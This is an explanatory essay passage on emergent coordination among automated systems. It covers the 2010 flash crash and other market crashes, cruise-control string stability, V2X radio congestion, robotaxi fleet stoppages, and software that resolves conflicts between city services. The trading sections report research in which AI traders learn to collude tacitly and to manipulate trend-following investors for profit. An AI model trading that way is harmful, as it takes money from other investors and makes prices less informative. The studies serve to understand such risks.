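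The public quote feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges, was delayed that afternoon. Some firms noticed, but most firms supplying buy and sell orders used faster feeds directly from the exchanges. According to the official report, the delays were not the primary factor. Doubts about the data seem to have done more damage than the delays.

The swing in the share price of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, shows how completely buyers withdrew. The shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. Berman was surprised that nobody in the market had put up $25 million to buy them at a 23% discount.

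In other shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Programs instructed to trade at any available price traded at these quotes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

The pauses are also an example of emergent coordination. Each firm's system stopped trading because of price movements that other firms' systems had helped cause, and each withdrawal gave the remaining firms another reason to leave. By contrast, when the exchange halted E-mini trading for everyone at once, buyers came back within five seconds.

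### Competing explanations

The main reason to blame the sell program is its size. Before the halt, investors sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program alone sold about 35,000. Without it, other investors would have sold roughly 45,000 and bought 50,000. This estimate is rough because the lower prices probably attracted some of the buyers.

The program cannot have been enough to cause the crash on its own, though, because it sold more than half of its contracts after the halt, while prices were rising. Berman says its individual trades did not match all the price movements, and its effect took several minutes to spread through other traders' reactions.

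Sources also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to blame for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's orders in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash* and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

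Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation is that the link between markets may have broken. An arbitrageur normally buys the E-mini when it is cheap relative to SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and sells SPY. If arbitrageurs stop, sellers of E-minis lose access to the investors who would buy the same shares through SPY. The two prices did fall by different amounts, more than 5% for the E-mini and over 6% for SPY. But trading firms told investigators that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares in the final minutes, so the link may have weakened rather than broken.

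The best-supported explanation is a shortage of buyers. Orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and then to about 1,000. The decline began hours before the sell program started. It was hard to see because the exchange published only the ten price levels closest to the last trade on each side, a range of about 0.25% of the price. Berman reports that orders very close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon while those further away disappeared.

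Some observers suspected manipulation, such as quote stuffing, in which high-frequency traders flood exchanges with orders to slow down their rivals. Berman says the SEC's analysis did not support the view that these firms directly caused the crash, by quote stuffing or any other means. But they had switched to net selling before 2:45 and, in his words, "did ride that wave down".

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, in a separate case of manipulation. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. On 6 May, his program had kept large sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours, which may have discouraged buyers by making supply look larger than it was. But according to the CFTC, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

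These explanations fit together fairly well. Buyers were scarce, a large program sold without regard to price, and fast traders resold its contracts to one another while arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares. The feedback view explains most of this. The crash didn't require traders to learn restraint or punish one another, and no vendor advised them all. Prices also recovered after a five-second halt, before anyone could have retrained or redesigned the programs.

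### Earlier crashes with a common rule

In 1987, many investors followed the same rule, called portfolio insurance, which was meant to limit losses by selling index futures as the market fell. On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%. The Brady report, a presidential task force's account of the crash, estimated that investors following typical portfolio insurance rules should have sold at least $12 billion by the previous Friday evening but had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the remaining sales were coming and sell first.

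How much of the fall this explains is uncertain. Share prices also fell sharply in many countries where few investors used portfolio insurance.

In August 2007, funds that picked shares by statistical rules lost heavily for three days, while the overall market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tested a simple version of this strategy on past prices. It lost almost 7% between 7 and 9 August and gained about 6% on 10 August. They suggested that a large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, which lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds and forced those funds to sell too. The explanation fits the rapid recovery, but they inferred the sale from prices and could not identify the fund.

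More varied strategies would have helped in 1987 and 2007, when the danger came from similar rules or holdings. Variety helped much less in 2010, because programs with different rules still reacted to the same falling prices.

### Smaller and faster crashes

Individual shares often have their own crashes, called mini flash crashes. Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden falls and jumps in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. People can't react that quickly, so programs must have done the trading.

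Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced many mini flash crashes to single large orders that swept through several exchanges at once. A price can fall and recover in this way even if every other program does nothing, so a crash does not by itself show that the programs were reacting to one another.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually traded against an extreme price move when it affected one share, which would help limit the move. When several shares made extreme moves together, the same traders took more liquidity than they supplied. This matches the limit on positions in 2010, since a firm can absorb one sudden sale but reaches its limit when every market falls at once.

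Larger crashes can begin with a simple mistake. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and its trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Several European indices fell briefly. The trader's mistake clearly caused the fall, rather than AI or coordination, although other traders' reactions may have deepened it.

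### Traders that learn to hold back

The 2010 programs followed rules that people had chosen. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that find their own rules through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments.

In one set of simulations, several trading programs had private information about an asset's value. If they all bought heavily on good news, the price quickly rose to that value and left little profit. They earned more if each bought less. The programs learned to hold back without communicating, and made larger profits than they would have by competing.

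Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two causes. In some markets, the programs learned to treat an unexpectedly large price movement as a sign that another trader had stopped holding back, and responded by trading aggressively for a while. This requires a fairly quiet market, because price movements caused by other investors can hide a rival's trades. In noisier markets, the programs held back because of a learning error. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money by bad luck, and after such a loss a program may stop trying aggressive trades altogether.

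These results support the learning view in some markets and the artefact view in others. They also concern a different danger from a crash. Traders who hold back make prices less informative and take money from other investors, but they do not sell everything at once.

### Traders that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a 2026 paper by Dou and Goldstein, addresses crashes more directly. It considers AI traders that can plan over many periods in a market with trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The planners can buy together to start a rise, wait for the trend followers to push prices higher, and then sell together. They can also begin by selling, which makes prices fall.

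An example shows the incentive. Suppose a share costs $100, and buying 10,000 shares raises the price by $1 while selling 10,000 lowers it by $1. Two planners buy 5,000 shares each, at an average of $100.50, and the price reaches $101. Trend followers then buy 8,000 shares, which takes it to $101.80. If the planners now sell together, they get $101.30 on average and make $4,000 each. The price drops to $100.80, then returns to $100 as the trend followers sell too. The trend followers lose $8,000, which equals the planners' combined gain.

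The planners face the same temptation as two shops that both charge high prices. If one planner sells before the other, it makes $5,250 and leaves the other with $2,750, so patience and the ability to notice a rival's sales should matter here too.

Other traders could also defeat the plan by selling as soon as the price rises above the share's real value. The paper assumes that these arbitrageurs have limited resources. That assumption is plausible for short periods, since the fast traders in 2010 could hold only a few thousand contracts. Over days or weeks, more capital would have time to enter the market.

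Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the result as a way for AI speculators to "manipulate positive-feedback investors" (trend followers). A regulator might well treat the strategy as manipulation if people had planned it, but it is harder to classify when programs have discovered it separately. The argument comes from a theoretical model, which shows that such a strategy can be profitable but not that any trading firm's software uses it.

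### Models that see the market alike

AI traders could also move together without any strategy, just because they interpret the same news in the same way. Suppose 1,000 investors each buy or sell one unit with equal probability. If their decisions are unrelated, most orders cancel out, and the net total is typically about 32 units bought or sold. If the decisions of every pair of investors have a correlation of 0.1, the net total is typically about 318 units. If all the investors follow the same model, it is 1,000.

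The example suggests that having several AI providers to choose from would help, but might not be enough. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may agree far more often than unrelated investors would. Even slight agreement makes the total order about ten times as variable as it would be if decisions were independent.

Lo, who co-wrote the study of August 2007, and other researchers have studied what could happen as more investors rely on generative AI. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) introduces their work with a thought experiment in which most investors use one dominant model. Klement, an investment strategist, usually avoids writing about simulations but makes an exception here because AI-driven investing does not yet have a major share of the market.

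Language-model agents also showed trading habits of their own when Ouyang and Sui (2026) had them trade with each other in a simulated auction. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, as trend followers do. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, a common mistake among human investors. Expecting price changes to continue makes rises and falls larger, while selling shares that have gained value should dampen rises.

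The agents' markets behaved much like classic laboratory markets with human traders, where prices can climb far above an asset's value and then collapse. When Ouyang and Sui changed the agents' prompts to strengthen or weaken particular habits, the size of the bubbles changed significantly. A company that gives thousands of customers the same trading assistant could therefore affect the market with a single line in the assistant's instructions.

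Together with the research on planning, this raises the possibility that ordinary investors' language models might act as the trend followers that more capable programs exploit. Ouyang and Sui did not test the two together.

*Ex Machina: Financial Stability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* studies investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Suppose 100 investors have $1 each in a fund, and anyone who leaves gets $1 back. Because the fund sells in a hurry, it must sell $1.25 of its holdings to raise each dollar. The remaining holdings later gain 10%. If 20 investors leave, each of the others ends up with about $1.03 and was right to stay. If 50 leave, the others get less than 83 cents each. Leaving is the better choice once 27 or more investors leave.

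Each investor's best decision depends on what the others will do. AI investors with similar beliefs could all stay invested when a mixed group would have panicked, or all leave when a mixed group would have stayed. *Ex Machina* argues for tools that assess how AI investors form beliefs and use information to make decisions.

### Would AI traders repeat 2010?

A crash like that of 2010 could happen again without any of these abilities if fast traders hold small positions, large sellers ignore the price, and most firms stop trading when their data look wrong. Replacing the old programs with AI would not by itself remove those conditions. A more capable selling program might recognise that traders passing the same contracts among themselves are not real demand, and slow down. But its owner could still tell it to finish by a deadline, and a cautious AI market maker might withdraw sooner than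 the systems of 2010 did.

Speed also limits what language models can do directly. A model that takes several seconds to answer could hardly have traded in the last 14 seconds before the halt, but it could have written or adjusted a faster program that did.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole meeting, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to predict the agents. Prices would then become harder to interpret. The interviews after the 2010 crash suggest how this could turn into a crisis, since firms stopped trading partly because they no longer knew what prices meant.

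Brunnermeier recommends separate markets to preserve a human fallback. In 2010, such separation might have slowed the crash's spread from futures to shares. But it would also have kept out the arbitrageurs who bought most of the E-minis that other investors did not want, so futures might have fallen further.

Bank of England officials have given similar warnings. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading programs based on neural networks could amplify shocks and might learn that doing so is profitable. The committee added in its April 2025 report on AI that firms relying on similar models could end up with similar positions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned about the subject in June 2026, and Hall did so again that November.

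Recent market falls provide little evidence for or against these warnings. On 23 February 2026, the Dow fell 800 points. The Daily Perspective's *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (2026) attributes this partly to an essay by the firm Citrini Research, written as a memo from June 2028, which imagined mass white-collar unemployment and a 38% fall in the S&P 500. The essay was about AI, but that does not mean AI traders caused the Dow's fall. People and programs may all have been reacting to the essay, which would not be emergent coordination unless some traders' sales also triggered others'.

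The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 is a better example of programs selling because other programs had sold. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money. Those forced sales lowered prices, which triggered more forced sales. On Binance, the largest exchange, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar briefly fell to about 65 cents, though it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the token as collateral using only its own market's prices, so some traders lost positions they would have kept if it had used prices from several exchanges. The rules that closed those positions were fixed and quite simple, much like those of portfolio insurance in 1987.

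## Does shared data steady traffic or unsettle it?

In the market crashes, falling prices triggered more selling. Braking can spread along a line of cars in a similar way. If each car brakes a little harder than the one ahead, a slight slowdown at the front can bring cars to a halt further back. The result is a phantom jam, one that isn't caused by an accident or roadworks.

### String stability

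A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of regular swings in speed, some fast and some slow. For each frequency they calculate a gain, which is the size of the following car's swing divided by the size of the swing of the car ahead. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use the standard condition that no frequency may grow from one car to the next:

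$$|\Gamma(j\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega \ge 0$$

where $|\Gamma(j\omega)|$ is the gain at frequency $\omega$.

Suppose every car has a gain of 1.1 at one frequency. If the lead car's speed dips by 5 km/h, the tenth car behind it slows by 5 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 13 km/h, and the twentieth by about 34 km/h.

In a line of different cars, the gains multiply. Two cars with gains of 1.15 followed by one with a gain of 0.7 give 1.15 × 1.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.93, so one damping car can offset two unstable ones. If the third car's gain were 0.8, it would damp too weakly and the disturbance would still grow.

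Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, spread six automated cars evenly among human drivers behind a lead car that held a constant speed. In a line of ten cars, the automated cars significantly reduced the growth of speed swings. In lines of 13 and 20, where they made up about half and a third of the followers, they had no significant effect.

This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because these automated cars didn't damp swings strongly. Swings grew slightly even in a seven-car line where every follower was automated. Human drivers also vary their speed unprompted, so new swings start behind each automated car. Traffic flow was also lower when automated cars made up more of the line.

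### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control uses sensors such as radar to keep a chosen gap to the car ahead. Early simulations gave promising results, and one suggested that congestion would almost disappear if 20% of vehicles had a suitable version.

The adaptive cruise control systems on sale did worse. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car changed speed on a fixed schedule, and the test car followed with cruise control on, at either its shortest or its longest gap setting. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, and according to these models, none of the seven cars was string stable at either setting.

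They then put seven identical sedans behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph, all with cruise control on the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. On average, each car's drop in speed was about 1.23 times that of the car ahead.

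In the fitted model, a car's acceleration depends on two things: how far the gap is from its target, with strength $k_1$, and how much faster the car ahead is moving, with strength $k_2$. The target gap grows with speed and is measured in seconds of driving, $h$. If the car reacted without delay, a general condition given by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, would reduce to

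$$k_1 h^2 + 2k_2 h \ge 2$$

For the sedan in the eight-car test, the left side is only 0.59 at the shortest setting, where $h$ is 0.82 seconds. At the longest setting, $h$ is 2.05 seconds, but the car also reacts more weakly, so the left side rises only to 0.74. With the stronger reactions of the shortest setting, the sedan would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds even with no delay. Gaps that long would reduce how many cars a lane can carry.

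The real sedan also had a delay of nearly a second. Including it in the fitted model gives these gains at the shortest setting:

| Time from one slowdown to the next | Gain per car | Size of the swing after seven cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.01 times the original |
| 20 seconds | 1.03 | 1.2 times |
| 40 seconds | 1.27 | 5.3 times |
| 80 seconds | 1.11 | 2.1 times |

A passenger might find this car smooth because it absorbs quick changes in speed, but it amplifies the slower swings typical of stop-and-go traffic. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues likewise found that a 2015 electric car was unstable but could damp some disturbances.

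European tests included more makers. In a Swedish test described in Korbmacher and colleagues' review, five cars from four makers took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react and were clearly unstable together. A test of ten cars in Hungary confirmed the instability. In another experiment, on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to carmakers' preference for a comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond.

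Researchers disagree about whether human drivers do better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed the Swedish and Hungarian data and found that 87.5% of its estimates for manual driving were stable, while the commercial systems were not. But in a 2008 experiment, 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle. Drivers in a supervised test may also pay closer attention than commuters.

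Evidence on newer systems is thin. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial systems were still not string stable, but the road tests they reviewed mostly used older cars. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, found that electric cars on cruise control kept steadier speeds than combustion cars and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. Their data come from the database that *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* introduced in 2020, so the result concerns the type of engine and not recent software. It might suggest that traffic will become smoother as electric cars spread, but the study analysed cars in pairs, which cannot show directly how a disturbance grows along a whole line.

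Unstable cruise control fits the feedback view well, since none of the cars gains anything from the jam.

### What radio messages add

A car's radar normally measures only the vehicle directly ahead. If each car takes two seconds to react, the sixth car in a line starts braking about ten seconds after the first. With V2X, the first car can broadcast that it is braking, and the sixth can receive the message within a fraction of a second, even if a lorry blocks its view.

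Cooperative adaptive cruise control uses messages from other cars to adjust the following distance. The car ahead sends its acceleration, so the follower can respond before the gap has changed noticeably. Messages from cars further ahead can help too, but they aren't essential. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a study in which using messages from only the car directly ahead made traffic much more stable.

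Field tests support this. In a 2014 comparison that the review describes, four cars were unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and stable with the cooperative version. In an earlier test, cars followed each other at a gap of 0.6 seconds, compared with the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds typical of ordinary systems. The tests used small groups of cars running software that researchers had installed, which is an easier case than a motorway full of cars with different makers' systems.

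Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, wanted different types of production car, including combustion and hybrid models, to set off from a traffic light together and stay less than 3 metres apart, so that more could cross on each green. The cars did so, with spacing errors below 20 centimetres as they set off. Each car used messages only from the car directly ahead, which keeps radio traffic low, and no manufacturer had to reveal confidential details of its engines.

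The researchers accepted that disturbances would grow along such a line, so they limited its length. Each car receives a count from the car ahead, adds one and passes it back. A car whose count exceeds the limit drops back to a longer gap, which grows with speed, and starts a new group.

A mixed line is also limited by its slowest-responding car, according to one result that Massow and colleagues cite. If messages arrive instantly, the shortest stable gap, in seconds, equals the longest engine and brake lag of any car in the line. In another result, the communication delay adds directly to the gap. If the longest lag is 0.5 seconds and the data are 0.4 seconds old, the gap has to be 0.9 seconds. The age of the data matters in practice, because messages from the cars in Modena were about 0.4 seconds apart on average.

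### Cars that damp waves for everyone else

A few well-programmed cars can also smooth traffic for drivers without special equipment. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers repeated the circular-track experiment with one controlled car among about 20 human drivers. Stop-and-go waves formed as before, and the controlled car then dissolved them.

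Smoothing traffic is harder on a motorway, because other drivers can change lanes into any gap. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested one controlled Toyota on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour of 16 November 2022. Without information about traffic further ahead, its software used the recent average speed of the car in front to estimate how fast traffic would move if there were no waves. The Toyota aimed for roughly that speed instead of copying every slowdown. Safety limits took priority when the gap to the car in front became too short.

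Roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles. Speeds varied about half as much behind the Toyota as in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and the speed swings reappeared about 600 metres back. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one car on one morning, and traffic in front of and behind it could have differed for other reasons.

The Toyota was part of a larger test with 100 vehicles. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a central speed planner that combined live traffic data from outside companies with data from the test vehicles, then sent each vehicle a target speed over the mobile network. The vehicles needed different controls because some accepted direct acceleration requests while others only let the software change the cruise control settings. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected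 And Automated Vehicles (CAV) In California* reported fewer phantom jams in the initial results, but researchers were still reviewing the data.

The planner is a shared data provider that openly and deliberately coordinates vehicles, so the smoother traffic it produces is not emergent. It does show that pooled data of the kind that may have raised rents can be useful on a road. Nearly all drivers gain from smoother traffic, and they are not rivals in the way landlords are.

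### When cars crowd the channel

Cars within range of each other share one radio channel. If too many transmit at once, messages collide and some are lost. Each car therefore measures how busy the channel is and adjusts how often it transmits. The cars create the load they are measuring, so this is another feedback loop.

In 2013, Gaurav Bansal, John Kenney and Charles Rohrs proposed a simple rule for it, called LIMERIC. At each step, a car changes its message rate $r$ to

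$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,r + \beta\,(G - R)$$

where $R$ is the total message rate of all cars in range, $G$ is the target for that total, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the car adjusts. With $K$ identical cars, any departure of the total from its resting level is multiplied at each step by $1 - \alpha - K\beta$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 1/150. With 150 cars in range, the multiplier is −0.1 and the total settles almost at once. With 300 cars, it is −1.1. The cars all cut their rates together, which leaves the channel underused, so they all raise them again. Above 285 cars, these swings grow with each step. The arithmetic is the same as for the two navigation apps, and a trial with a few dozen cars would not reveal the problem. Bansal, Kenney and Rohrs dealt with it by capping how much a car can change its rate in one step.

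The rule can also treat some makers' cars unfairly. Suppose the target is 1,100 messages a second and maker A's cars use the values above, while maker B's use a $\beta$ half as large:

| Cars in range | Messages per second from each A car | Messages per second from each B car |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from A | 5.1 | none present |
| 200 from B | none present | 4.8 |
| 100 from each | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Cars from makers A and B behave almost identically when each maker's cars are tested separately. When the two are mixed, A's cars permanently send twice as many messages as B's, because B's cars more readily reduce how often they send. The cars following B's therefore have older data and need longer gaps to stay stable. Common standards can prevent this if they prescribe the same parameter values for every maker.

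Messages can also spread mistakes. Some V2X messages describe objects that a car's sensors have detected, so that other cars can avoid a pedestrian they cannot see. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is at a certain spot are 1 to 20, and a sensor is ten times as likely to report one when someone is there as when nobody is. One report raises the probability to 33%, and two independent reports raise it to 83%. But if a second car only repeats the first car's report, the probability should stay at 33%. A third car that treats the two reports as independent may brake hard when no one is there, and the cars behind it will brake too.

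The danger is greater when the first car receives its own report back from the second and treats it as confirmation. Labelling each report with the sensor it came from would prevent this, provided every maker's cars keep the label. Even Massow and colleagues' simple count depends on every car passing it on correctly. If a car in the middle of a line restarted the count at zero by mistake, the line could grow well beyond its safe length. Mistakes like these can do as much harm as deliberately false messages.

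### How far V2X has come

Few roads have enough equipped cars yet for these problems to appear, so most of the evidence about crowded channels comes from calculation and simulation. Some European production cars already send V2X messages, but the American test sites described earlier were still running demonstrations in the summer of 2026. Under its 2024 plan, the US government aims to cover the whole National Highway System by 2036.

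Cooperative cruise control also requires much more than broadcasting a position. Massow and colleagues had to retrofit their cars and controlled the engines through the manufacturers' own interface. Korbmacher and colleagues describe adoption as limited and expect widespread use to require substantial changes to roads and regulations.

### Two fleets that stopped

The best-known stoppages of automated cars so far did not depend on V2X. Each involved a single company's robotaxis (driverless taxis).

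On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for a reply.

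This can happen quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 15 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car waits 15 minutes. A car alone in the city would have had its answer almost immediately. The delays therefore came partly from the cars' effect on one another, so the case is close to emergent coordination, although one company designed both the cars and the support system.

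On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese technology company, stopped on main roads across Wuhan, and the evidence suggests a shared failure. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that 80 to 100 robotaxis stopped, that there were several rear-end crashes, and that a passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

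The police's preliminary finding was a system fault. 凤凰网科技 reported that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. But Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By then it had restarted the service in some outer districts, after a suspension of about four months.

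If the reported cause is right, the cars in Wuhan were all reacting to the same fault, and each would have stopped even if all the others had been switched off, however coordinated the stoppage looked from the street.

Neither case is direct evidence about mixed fleets. Cars from several companies would probably not all lose the same cloud connection, so some should keep moving after a failure like the one in Wuhan. They could still get stuck behind the stopped cars, and companies that use the same mobile network could lose their connections at the same time. A power cut would affect every company's cars at once and could also shut down the roadside units that broadcast signal timings, unless they had backup power.

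The proposed remedies differ accordingly. A draft Chinese national standard would require automated cars to handle communication failures on their own. Waymo chose to send its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights without requesting help as often. Only Waymo's cars receive that information, so another company's robotaxi at the same junction would have to detect the power cut itself.

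## What happens when separate city services and home devices act on the same data?

A traffic signal may receive conflicting commands from different city services. An emergency service may request green for an approaching ambulance while a congestion service requests red to clear a queue on the cross street. Ma and colleagues call this a device conflict in their 2017 work on CityGuard, a program that checks city services' commands before they take effect. Commands can also conflict without being direct opposites. One service may tell automated vehicles to drive at 70 mph while another tells them to drive at 60, or an ambulance route may need ten minutes of green at a junction where the congestion service needs red every two minutes.

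Services that share no device can still have an environmental conflict, because they affect the same streets and air. For example, a congestion service may send cars into an area that an emergency service is evacuating. Such conflicts are harder to notice when the actions are harmful only in combination.

Suppose the daytime noise limit in a shopping area is 60 decibels. A street event makes 58 decibels of noise, and emergency vehicles nearby also make 58. Decibels are logarithmic, so the combined level is

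$$10\log_{10}\left(10^{5.8} + 10^{5.8}\right) \approx 61$$

Each service complies with the noise limit, but their combined noise on the street exceeds it. Setting a stricter limit for each service would be a clumsy solution. Two equally loud services would each have to stay below 57 decibels, and ten would each have to stay below 50, even when only one of them was running.

The noise doesn't meet the strict test for emergent coordination, because each service would have made just as much noise with the other switched off. It would meet the test if the services reacted to each other, for example if a noise service diverted traffic and a congestion service then sent it back.

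### How CityGuard checks a command

CityGuard intercepts each command a service sends to the devices it controls and tests it in a simulated city that starts from current conditions. If the result breaks one of the city's requirements, such as a ten-second limit on an ambulance's wait at a junction, CityGuard rejects the command and warns the service.

CityGuard then checks for contradictory commands to the same device and simulates the remaining commands together. In the noise example, each command would pass if simulated alone, but the two would fail when simulated together.

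CityGuard keeps the command whose category ranks higher in an order chosen by the city, for example safety first, then emergencies, the environment and traffic. If both commands belong to the same category, it keeps the one that performed better in the simulation.

The method depends on good forecasts and clear rules. CityGuard assumes people will follow a service's instructions, though it keeps monitoring the city in case they don't. It has no access to a service's internal safety rules. City departments write their requirements in English, and the researchers had to translate them into measurable limits by hand.

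### The Manhattan simulation

Ma and colleagues tested CityGuard in a simulation of lower Manhattan with 454 traffic lights and traffic volumes based on counts from 2013 and 2014. They ran ten kinds of service at 20 places.

The researchers first ran each kind of service without the others. Five of the ten kinds caused a total of 20 collisions, and CityGuard prevented all of them. These were not necessarily crashes, because the study counted a collision whenever a vehicle came closer than its minimum distance to the one ahead. The service that blocks streets around an accident raised the average wait for emergency vehicles from 9.5 to 19.3 seconds, and CityGuard brought it back below 10. These results show that CityGuard can restrain a badly designed service, but they provide little evidence about conflicts between services.

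The better evidence on conflicts comes from running several kinds of service together. Collisions increased sharply once more than seven services were active, but there were none with CityGuard. With all ten services active, CityGuard reduced waiting times by 35%.

Device conflicts were also very common. In one simulated hour, 31,312 of the congestion service's 42,048 commands conflicted with the air pollution service. The congestion service issued a command about every 1.7 seconds at each of the 20 places, so the count probably includes the same conflict many times.

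The test also favoured CityGuard because CityGuard used SUMO to predict the effects of commands, and SUMO was also the traffic simulator that represented the city. Its forecasts would be less accurate on real streets.

### From rejecting commands to offering choices

Always favouring the higher-ranked service can solve one problem and worsen another. *CityResolver* (Ma, Stankovic and Feng, 2018) presents a successor that gives city staff several options and predicts the consequences of each.

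In their example, a traffic service wants seven signals on First Avenue to stay green for five minutes. An emergency service wants three green signals on East 4th Street, which crosses First Avenue. CityResolver gives each traffic command a weight of 1 and each emergency command a weight of 2, then looks for compatible combinations with a high total:

- The highest-scoring option drops only the traffic service's command at the crossing. It keeps six traffic commands and all three emergency commands, for a score of 12.
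- Another option keeps all seven traffic commands but only one emergency command, for a score of 9.

CityResolver then simulates the options and checks them against requirements written in a formal language. For example,

$$\Box_{(0,25)}(\text{Noise} < 50)$$

means that noise must stay below 50 decibels throughout the next 25 minutes. One option might exceed the limit slightly for 12 minutes, and another might exceed it by much more for two. The first is better if the city cares most about the worst moment, and the second if it cares about the length of the disturbance. CityResolver reports both measures, along with one that combines them.

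The researchers compared the two systems on five conflicts, again in a simulated Manhattan but with services at 140 places. The table gives the number of requirement violations:

| Services in conflict | No control | CityGuard | CityResolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Traffic, parking, event | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two air quality services, noise, event | 15 | 8 | 1 |
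| Emergency, accident, infrastructure, pedestrian, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

In the first conflict, CityGuard cut the emergency vehicles' wait from 21 seconds to 6.7, but carbon monoxide emissions rose by 28%. With CityResolver, the wait was slightly longer, at 9.8 seconds, but emissions fell by a quarter.

A later paper, *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (Ma, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), examined 1,000 rules from more than 70 cities. About half concerned a total, average or extreme value across an area, such as the average noise within a kilometre of each school. Such rules matter for combined effects because a monitor that checks each sensor separately can miss a breach of a limit on the total. The formal language that CityResolver used could express only 18% of the 1,000 rules, while the paper's new language could express 95%.

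*CitySpec* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) automated the translation of English requirements into formal ones and raised the share of sentences translated correctly from 59% to 87%. At that rate, about one sentence in eight would still be wrong, so city staff would need to check the translations before a watchdog enforced them.

*DeResolver*, by Yuan, Ma and colleagues, lets the services negotiate the setting of a shared device instead of having a central program choose it. One service proposes a setting, and the others accept or reject it until they agree or run out of time. In a simulation based on real traffic records, negotiation reduced pedestrians' waiting time by 33% and pollution by 12% compared with a fixed ranking, but vehicles waited 7% longer. The method assumes that every service is honest, and a central detector must still detect the conflict first.

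### How often do real services conflict?

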